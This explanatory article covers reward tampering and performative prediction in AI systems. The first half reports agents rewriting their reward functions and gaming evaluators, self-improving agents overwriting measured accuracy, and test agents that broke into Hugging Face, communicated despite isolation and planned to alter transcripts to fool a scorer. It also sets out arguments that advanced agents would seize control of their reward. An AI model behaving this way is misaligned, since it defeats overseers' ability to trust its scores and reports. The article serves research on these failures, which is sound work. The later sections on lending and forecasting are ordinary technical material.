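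The counterfactual design uses the default-policy construction that Armstrong and colleagues applied to the child. In the gridworld, the default is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the default would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, and it maximises that function. The designers no longer have to specify how reliable the user is, but the agent must be able to learn the process that produces the user's corrections, and that process must work the same way in the real world as in the imagined one. As in the envelope example, the agent may still ignore some real corrections.

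Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn the intended reward while giving it no foresight about changes to its learning process. The agent can then plan for several possible goals but has no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process if it goes wrong. They prefer such designs to locking up or encrypting the reward function because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

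### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of this protects the information that reaches the reward function. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent control its own observations. In Everitt and colleagues' version, a highly capable AI builds the box around both itself and its reward function. The function stays intact and processes its inputs as its designers intended, but the inputs are false.

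In the gridworld version, the agent and its reward function receive a view of only four tiles at a time. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to this view that stays there as the agent moves. Reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. A standard agent's best policy is to fill the view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't help, because that function would also give the doctored view a high score.

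Covering the lens also blocks the agent's own view, because it uses the same camera to find its way around. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see. Giving the evaluator its own sensor therefore leaves the agent with less reason to avoid tampering, if it can reach that sensor.

One remedy is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. For example, the function could give reward only if the agent goes one step up, one step right and then stops, which is the best way to collect the diamond. This works whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but designers who know that policy could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success across many histories, including ones with doctored observations.

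Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent saw the real diamond before it covered its lens, and it can clear the lens later, so its model will predict future observations better if it tracks where the diamond really is. The reward function can then score that belief. But it must interpret the agent's internal representation, which may change as the agent learns. Suppose one version of the model encodes 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old version would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent with foresight may therefore try to prevent changes to its predictive model, just as it protected its reward function. And if no observation ever reveals whether the task is done, the agent's beliefs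 won't contain that information either.

### When a reward could stand for itself

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended reward concerns the world and not the messages about it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent left to work out its goal from rewards may not make that distinction. Suppose people send a robot a large reward whenever a room is tidy. The robot could conclude that they want the room tidy or that they want the reward sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. To test them against each other, it would have to make the reward arrive while the room is a mess. If it succeeds, the reward arrives as the second explanation predicts, and no observation can ever refute that explanation. The robot therefore has a reason to take control of how its rewards are sent.

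The argument assumes that the agent will think of the second explanation, will not start with a strong bias against it, and will find the experiment worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent has some way to intervene and can outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that a system restricted to simple actions may have no way to intervene, whereas internet access gives an advanced one many complex options. The assumption about bias seems the most open to challenge, because designers may be able to influence which explanations an agent favours. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter nevertheless concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

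### Whether trained agents want reward

The most influential objection is that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that are trying to get reward at all. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, made this case in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which in their simplest form change a network's weights $w$ after an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

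$$\Delta w = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. A positive reward $R$ makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward determines the size and direction of the update, but nothing in the formula requires the policy $\pi_w$ to represent reward or aim for it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer clears up rubbish. TurnTrout compares this with people who avoid cocaine because they understand what it does to the brain's reward system.

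Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy typically require the agent to try every action, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. These proofs therefore don't show that a real robot would learn to rewrite its reward function. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show this either, because if the robot is rewarded only when it clears up rubbish, training selects just as strongly for clearing up rubbish. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care about many other things.

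The objection doesn't apply to every agent. An agent that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the most predicted reward is aiming at reward by construction, and TurnTrout accepts that some idealised agents of this kind would seize control of it. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern as arguing that the same holds for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether the objection applies therefore depends largely on how far an agent chooses its actions by searching at run time. *Two notions of a goal* adds that once a system's training has ended, reward no longer shapes its dispositions, and the system only acts on those it has. In a system that keeps learning, reward continues to shape its dispositions while it acts on them, so it is harder to separate what trained the system from what it pursues.

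Language models also complicate the 2022 essay's argument that an agent early in training would not yet have thoughts about reward that training could reinforce. They have read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins. TurnTrout concedes this in a later essay and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, partly because models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that wants reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

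That essay also describes what evidence would prove him wrong. When a model clearly has to choose between doing the task and getting more reward, it would have to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. It would have to learn this from ordinary reinforcement learning and try to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding the answers to a programming test doesn't count, because it games the evaluator without changing it. Writing "to get higher reward, I should do X" isn't enough either, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

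### Language models within reach of their scores

In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, models trained on increasingly gameable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward function. TurnTrout gives the count as 8 cases in 33,000 trials and takes it as support for his view, since the models almost never used an obvious opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives more weight to the finding that neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The rate is far too low to suggest a general drive for reward, but a designer cannot assume that standard safety training will bring it to zero.

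In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of classic safety gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them. One of the worlds tests input tampering, though the set does not include the rocks and diamonds world. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. The average scores over 100 episodes for each model were as follows.

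| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward for tomatoes really watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the models scored higher on apparent watering than on actual watering. None came close to the score of about 55 that fully exploiting the bucket would have earned. The prompts also left out the purpose of each world, so a model could not have inferred that the bucket was off limits. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of intent to deceive the evaluator.

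The same study includes a test related to the user's tile. In this test, a square may shut the agent down, and safe behaviour means not evading it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly the maximum safety score, but only because it mistook the square for an object to collect. When the environment shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the worlds. Gaming earns reward in two of these, though neither lets the agent alter its evaluator. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrows, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden reward ended near 0. The untrained models had shown no such gap, so training produced it. In another of the worlds, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the same sort of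 failure but did not prevent it, and giving more precise credit to individual steps made no difference. The models found a high-reward habit so quickly that they never tried the intended route. In a separate test without training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told to.

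Self-improving agents come closer to the situation that Schmidhuber worried about. They repeatedly rewrite their *harness*, the code that runs a language model, gives it tools and, in some systems, scores and records its results. A selection procedure then keeps the versions that score best. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined the published records of four such systems and of ScientistOne, a research agent that edits its workspace but not its harness. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to flag changes that made results misleading or broke rules about permissions, records or completeness. One example is a two-line edit, hidden among harmless ones, that overwrote the measured accuracy with a perfect score.

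| System | Iterations with at least one flagged change | Flagged changes inherited by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Records too incomplete to tell |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80 to 100 iterations, and some changes from the first ten iterations were still present at the end. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of the flagged changes affected the evaluation code, while in ADAS the largest share affected how the agent ran.

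These rates depend heavily on the accuracy of the auditor, Luna, which Wang and colleagues measured by planting pairs of harmful and harmless edits in real records. Luna found 74.9 percent of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. That error rate applies to single edits, whereas the table counts whole iterations. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3 percent chance of a false alarm, Luna would wrongly flag the iteration 48 percent of the time. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble harmful ones. The exact percentages should still be treated with caution, but the differences between systems are too large to dismiss easily, since the same auditor examined all of them.

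The audit's definitions deliberately leave out intention, so they can't be used to determine whether any of these agents was pursuing a higher score. The audit doesn't need to settle that, because selection can keep edits that inflate the score even if nobody intended them to, just as it filled the school with cheerful pupils.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack and draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim appears to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers.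 Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the reason agents gave most often was to learn enough about the scorer to trick it or tamper with it.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of an unintended flaw in the test. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI had never switched on. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, they meant to deceive the automated scorer, not a person.

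This is much closer to reward-seeking than a robot merely learning to clear up rubbish, and it fits poorly with the idea that models find unintended solutions only by accident. It still doesn't meet TurnTrout's standard. An agent with an impossible task can't choose between doing the task and getting the score, so its behaviour doesn't show which it would prefer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for agents that care only about their own reward, but those that thought they were already disqualified risked little by doing so. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and it relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse much of the material. A cleaner test would give similar agents tasks they can complete, along with an easy way to raise their scores without completing them.

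## A lender whose scoring model changes its borrowers

A credit-scoring model's predictions can change the data on which the lender scores and retrains it. The model makes no plans and cannot edit the code that computes its error, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for their scorer. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the lender charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments then make a default more likely. The model therefore helps produce the borrower outcomes used to evaluate it.

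*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its name in machine learning and a mathematical framework. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to sentences that perform an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologise".

A lender's model can change its data in several ways. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of interest rates from that of applicants who change their finances to look safer. They suggest that the lender could handle the effect of interest rates by predicting the risk of default at each rate. Changes in applicants' finances are harder to deal with because they break the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers. Rejections can also affect the data. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak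 (2025) point out that a lender's future data may include only the loans it approved, so it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Scoring a model on the data it produces

Ordinary supervised learning looks for the model that makes the smallest average error on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of applicants' features and outcomes once the lender uses that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss (its error) on a data point $z$, then its *performative risk* is

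$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameters appear twice, once because the model makes the predictions and once because it affects the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

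In this second definition, the data stay fixed while the lender compares models. If a lender retrains a stable model on its latest borrowers, it gets the same model back. When a lender uses an optimal model, another model might fit the current data better, but switching to it would change the data and could remove that advantage.

The lender can check that a model is stable using only the data that this model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the lender would have to know what data every alternative would produce. Optimality also requires much stricter mathematical conditions, and most research has aimed for stability, according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026).

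### When repeated retraining settles down

The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the newest data, deploy the result and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The three constants measure different things:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, counted as the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
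- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A large $\gamma$ means a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point is hard to shift.

Suppose the lender could start from either of two models a distance of 1 apart. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, and the retrained models are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model.

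If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does, and did the same for losses that are not smooth or not strongly convex. In one of these cases, the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although a stable model exists at 0. But the condition covers the worst case, so retraining may still converge when the condition is not met.

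They tested this with a simulated lender, using real credit records but an invented rule for how people respond. The data described 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Applicants could adjust three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against the cost of changing these features, which led to the rule

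$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\theta.$$

If the model treated open credit lines as a sign of risk, for example, applicants reported fewer of them. A larger $\varepsilon$ made changes easier, so applicants made bigger ones. The applicants' chance of defaulting stayed the same, so the simulation captures applicants making themselves look safer but not the effect of interest rates on default.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. Of the values tested, only $\varepsilon = 0.01$ satisfied the theorem's condition, since the cutoff in this simulation was at most about 0.027. A slower version, which took a single gradient step between deployments, also converged for small values of $\varepsilon$, although none of them met the theory's stricter condition for that method. The theorem's condition therefore seems stricter than necessary for this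 kind of lender, though the result depends on how the researchers modeled applicants' behavior.

### A coin that leans towards its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same formulas can describe a lender with two kinds of applicant, labelled $x = 1$ (riskier) and $x = -1$ (safer). The model predicts that an applicant will default with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta x$. The actual probability is

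$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x,$$

where $\mu$ is the difference in risk that exists anyway and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence. Let $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the lender predicted 50 percent for everyone, riskier applicants would default 60 percent of the time and safer ones 40 percent. Every extra 10 points of predicted risk add 2 points of actual risk.

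The lender retrains by setting its next prediction equal to the default rate it has just observed, so $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Starting from 0, the values of $\theta$ are 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and so on, approaching the stable value

$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.125.$$

To find the optimal model, add the two sources of expected squared loss. An outcome with probability $p$ has an unavoidable loss of $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. A wrong forecast adds the square of its error. For this lender, the sum simplifies to

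$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$\theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} \approx 0.167.$$

| Riskier applicants | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of default | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Actual chance of default | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Loss because outcomes are uncertain | 0.2344 | 0.2322 |
| Loss because the forecast is wrong | 0 | 0.0011 |
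| Total expected squared loss | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The stable model's forecasts exactly match the default rates that result from using it. The optimal model overstates the risk of riskier applicants by more than 3 percentage points and understates that of safer applicants by as much. It still has the lower loss, because its exaggerated forecasts push both groups' default rates further from 50 percent, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. As a result, more of the riskier applicants default than under the stable model.

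The gain here is tiny, but it grows with the model's influence. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.35, the optimal model would predict that 83 percent of riskier applicants will default when only 72 percent do. If $\varepsilon$ were negative, so that forecasts tended to defeat themselves, the optimal model would understate the difference between the groups, because a bolder forecast would push outcomes towards 50 percent. (Later, a forecaster faces a similar temptation when it is scored on an outcome that its published forecast affects.)

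### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split performative risk into a part that a firm can reduce by learning and a part that it can reduce by steering people. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on the data that an earlier model $\phi$ produced. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \big(R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big).$$

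The first term is the new model's loss on existing data. The bracketed term is how much that loss changes when deploying the model shifts the data.

Suppose the lender uses the stable model above and considers replacing it with the optimal one. On existing data, the optimal model's loss is 0.0017 higher, so the lender would reject it. Once deployed, though, the optimal model makes borrowers more predictable, which reduces its loss by 0.0028 and leaves it 0.0010 below the stable model's.

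Retraining uses only the first term. Each new model may change the borrowers, but training doesn't reward it for this because the data are already fixed when the lender fits it. Similarly, the pupil has no reason to doctor the teacher's folder when the new marking guide comes out too late to help. Retraining to stability therefore adapts to the shift in the data, while minimising performative risk rewards a model for causing a shift that lowers its loss. The stable model still raises defaults among riskier applicants from 60 to 62.5 percent, even though nothing in its training favours this.

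A lender can reward models for steering borrowers even if its code doesn't explicitly minimise performative risk. Hardt and colleagues count choosing a model through randomised experiments or A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions) as optimising after deployment. If a lender trains several models on old data and keeps the one with the lowest error in a live trial, it may select the model that makes its borrowers easiest to predict.

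Steering can also make people spend money or effort without changing whether they repay. Hardt and colleagues analyse a firm that accepts everyone above a cutoff. Suppose that applicants with a credit score of 600 repay half the time, and that people will raise their score by up to 20 points to get a loan, without becoming any safer. A lender that trained on honest scores would set the cutoff at 600, and applicants whose honest score is 580 would get in. The performatively optimal cutoff is 620. The lender then accepts exactly those who started at 600 or above, but everyone who started between 600 and 620 has to inflate their score to get a loan they already deserved. For someone who started at 600, the effort cancels out the loan's entire benefit.

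### How far a firm can steer people

How much a firm can gain in this way depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its *performative power* and define it as

$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of people who deal with the firm, $z(u)$ is person $u$'s data now, and $z_f(u)$ is what those data would be if the firm switched to model $f$. Performative power is the largest average change across everyone in $U$ that any model available to the firm could cause. If the most disruptive model available to a lender would make one applicant in ten close one credit line and change nothing else, the lender's performative power would be 0.1 credit lines.

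This limits how much a firm can gain by steering. If the firm trains its model on past data in the ordinary way, its performative risk is at most $4L_zP$ above the lowest possible, where $L_z$ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with little power (a small $P$) therefore loses little by just learning from its data.

Competition can remove this power. In the same paper's model of strategic applicants, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power at equilibrium, however much people value the service. This result assumes that people always move to whichever firm offers them more, which borrowers may find hard to do. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each individual has the most power.

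The empirical estimates come from internet search, where researchers can change the order of results and count clicks. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier estimate that an advert in the top slot gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing than one in the second, which is 21 percent of the second slot's average click rate. This difference gives a lower bound on the search firm's power.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The extension recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent. These small changes had large effects on what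 people clicked on at that moment, but the results do not show that the search engine changed what people wanted. Hardt and colleagues also stress that such power is not necessarily harmful, because a firm could use it to people's benefit.

### Stability when people react strongly

The convergence theorem requires people's data to change smoothly and only slightly. Many real decisions involve a cutoff, so a tiny change in a score can decide whether someone gets a loan. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, and the cycle repeats forever with a squared loss of 1 each time.

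*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the lender pick a model at random from a mixture for each applicant. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The paper's theorem uses *regret*, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If a learning algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is $\mathrm{Regret}_T$, an equal mixture of its $T$ models is stable to within $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$. For many standard algorithms, including gradient descent with convex losses, this quantity shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

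The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to a model. Its proof uses regret guarantees that hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data used to score it, so they also cover borrowers who react to the model. The rest of the proof shows that random variation in which borrowers appear averages out.

In the example with the jump, if the lender retrains on its whole history instead of just the latest round, its predictions approach one half and its loss falls to about 0.25, which in this case is also the performative optimum.

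Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution. But a lender that uses a mixture may give different scores to two identical applicants. And stability only means that the lender has no reason to replace its mixture with a single model, so a stable mixture may still be bad for borrowers.

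Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes another approach and keeps a single model. Suppose an applicant's risk, measured relative to the average, is $s + bf$, where $s$ is the part that does not depend on the lender, $f$ is the lender's prediction and $b$ is the strength of its influence. If the lender adds a penalty of $\delta f^2$ for extreme predictions, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

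With $b = 2$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. Keeping $b = 2$ but adding a penalty with $\delta = 4$ makes the predictions settle at $s/3$, and each round shrinks their distance from that fixed point to two fifths of what it was. These predictions are the wrong size, but they rank applicants correctly by $s$. With no penalty and $b = 0.2$, the formula gives the stable model from the coin example.

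This is reassuring only if the lender influences everyone about equally. Suppose one applicant has $s = 0.15$ and is not influenced by the lender, while another has $s = 0.10$ and $b = 0.5$, perhaps because a higher interest rate would hurt them more. With no penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 0.15 for the first and 0.20 for the second, reversing their order. The lender's records would match the new order, because treating the second applicant as riskier makes them riskier. Hardt's equations allow the lender's influence to vary between applicants and show that the stable predictions need not follow the underlying signal.

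### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

These convergence results mostly concern a lender that deploys its models to the people it wants to learn about. But a lender might test a model in one region before using it nationwide. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well such a model will work on people outside the trial. They prove upper limits on its extra error that rise with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the trial makes the model look far better than it is.

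Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which may help those people find work. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or 3 percent, had at least one change in their recorded features. The researchers treat these changes as responses to a model's predictions, although they had no record of actual predictions. They calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that a retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. The limited sample size accounts for 0.01 of that bound, and the 3 percent of people whose features changed account for the other 0.29.

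A limit of 0.3 is loose, given that predicting 50 percent for everybody scores about 0.69 on the same scale. The researchers could guarantee little without knowing how people respond, and the real error could be much smaller. They recommend deploying the first model, trained before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee. The later rounds of the trial are still useful for estimating how many people will change once the model reaches everyone.

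## A forecaster whose published forecast changes the outcome

A newspaper that forecasts a bank run makes a single prediction that all the depositors who could cause the run can read, whereas a lender makes a separate prediction about each applicant. If the forecast frightens depositors, they withdraw their money, making a run more likely. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of feedback makes economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023).

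Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes choose one that is still correct after they react. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of a bank run once the newspaper has published the forecast $p$. The forecast is correct if $f(p) = p$, and mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of $f$. Suppose that

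$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.$$

If the newspaper forecasts 0.2, the true probability is 0.4, so the forecast is too low. If it forecasts 0.6, the true probability is also 0.6.

A fixed point exists if $f$ is continuous, that is, if a small change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. When the forecast is 0, the true probability cannot be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

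To find that point, the forecaster has to know $f$, including how far people will believe the forecast. For example, if depositors reacted only half as strongly, $f(p)$ would be $0.3 + 0.25p$ and the correct forecast would be 0.4. If a newspaper then published 0.6, the true probability would be 0.45. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers knowing $f$ so demanding that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even where one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

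There may also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct if published. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the forecast that probably saves the bank over the one that probably ruins it.

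If the outcome's probability doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Every forecast is wrong if distancing always prevents many cases and its absence always leads to them.

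Randomising helps here too. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are right on average, however people react. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could flip a coin to choose between publishing 49 and 51 percent. There would be many cases half the time, so the forecasts would be about right on average, but they would make the outcome look uncertain when the coin flip had already decided it. Perdomo shows that forecasts can satisfy demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

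### Why a false forecast can score better

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which can serve as the forecaster's pay or as an AI system's training signal. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ can do no better on average than to report $q$, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. One strictly proper rule gives a penalty of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As with the lender's squared loss, the expected penalty is the sum of a penalty for inaccuracy, $(p - q)^2$, and a penalty for uncertainty, $q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is now the true probability. If the forecast has no effect on $q$, the forecaster can reduce only the penalty for inaccuracy, so honest reporting is best. In a 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the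 forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

The newspaper's forecast does influence the event, so it changes both charges:

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Charge for inaccuracy | Charge for uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

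The total works out to $0.3 - 0.1p$, so the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of a run from 60 to 80 percent, so it still overstates the risk by 20 percentage points. The direction of the exaggeration depends on the constant term in $f(p)$. If $f(p)$ were $0.2 + 0.5p$, the correct forecast would be 0.4 and the best-scoring one would be 0, which would reduce the chance of a run to 20 percent. The rule rewards forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict, whether or not they help the bank.

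Other strictly proper rules have the same problem. The logarithmic rule, which is the basis of the usual training loss for language models, gives an infinite penalty for calling an event certain if it doesn't happen. Under this rule, the best forecast in the original example is about 82 percent, when the true probability is 71 percent.

Like the lender's retrained model, a forecaster trained only on past data gets no reward for influencing the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes several ways a forecaster might still come to exploit that influence. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best in use, much as a lender might after a live trial. A model might also learn from historical data to aim for a good score, and keep doing so once its forecasts affect outcomes.

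### Limits on the error, and rules that reduce it

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some case where there is exactly one correct forecast. They also derive a condition that shows how large the error can be. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a correct forecast $p$. With two outcomes, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

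The left side is the error, and $f'(p)$ on the right is the forecaster's influence, or how much the true probability rises as the forecast rises. For the squared error, $G'(p)/G''(p)$ equals $p - \frac{1}{2}$, so the best forecast is correct only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the forecast is exactly one half. If the influence is at most 0.5, as in the bank example, the error is at most 25 percentage points.

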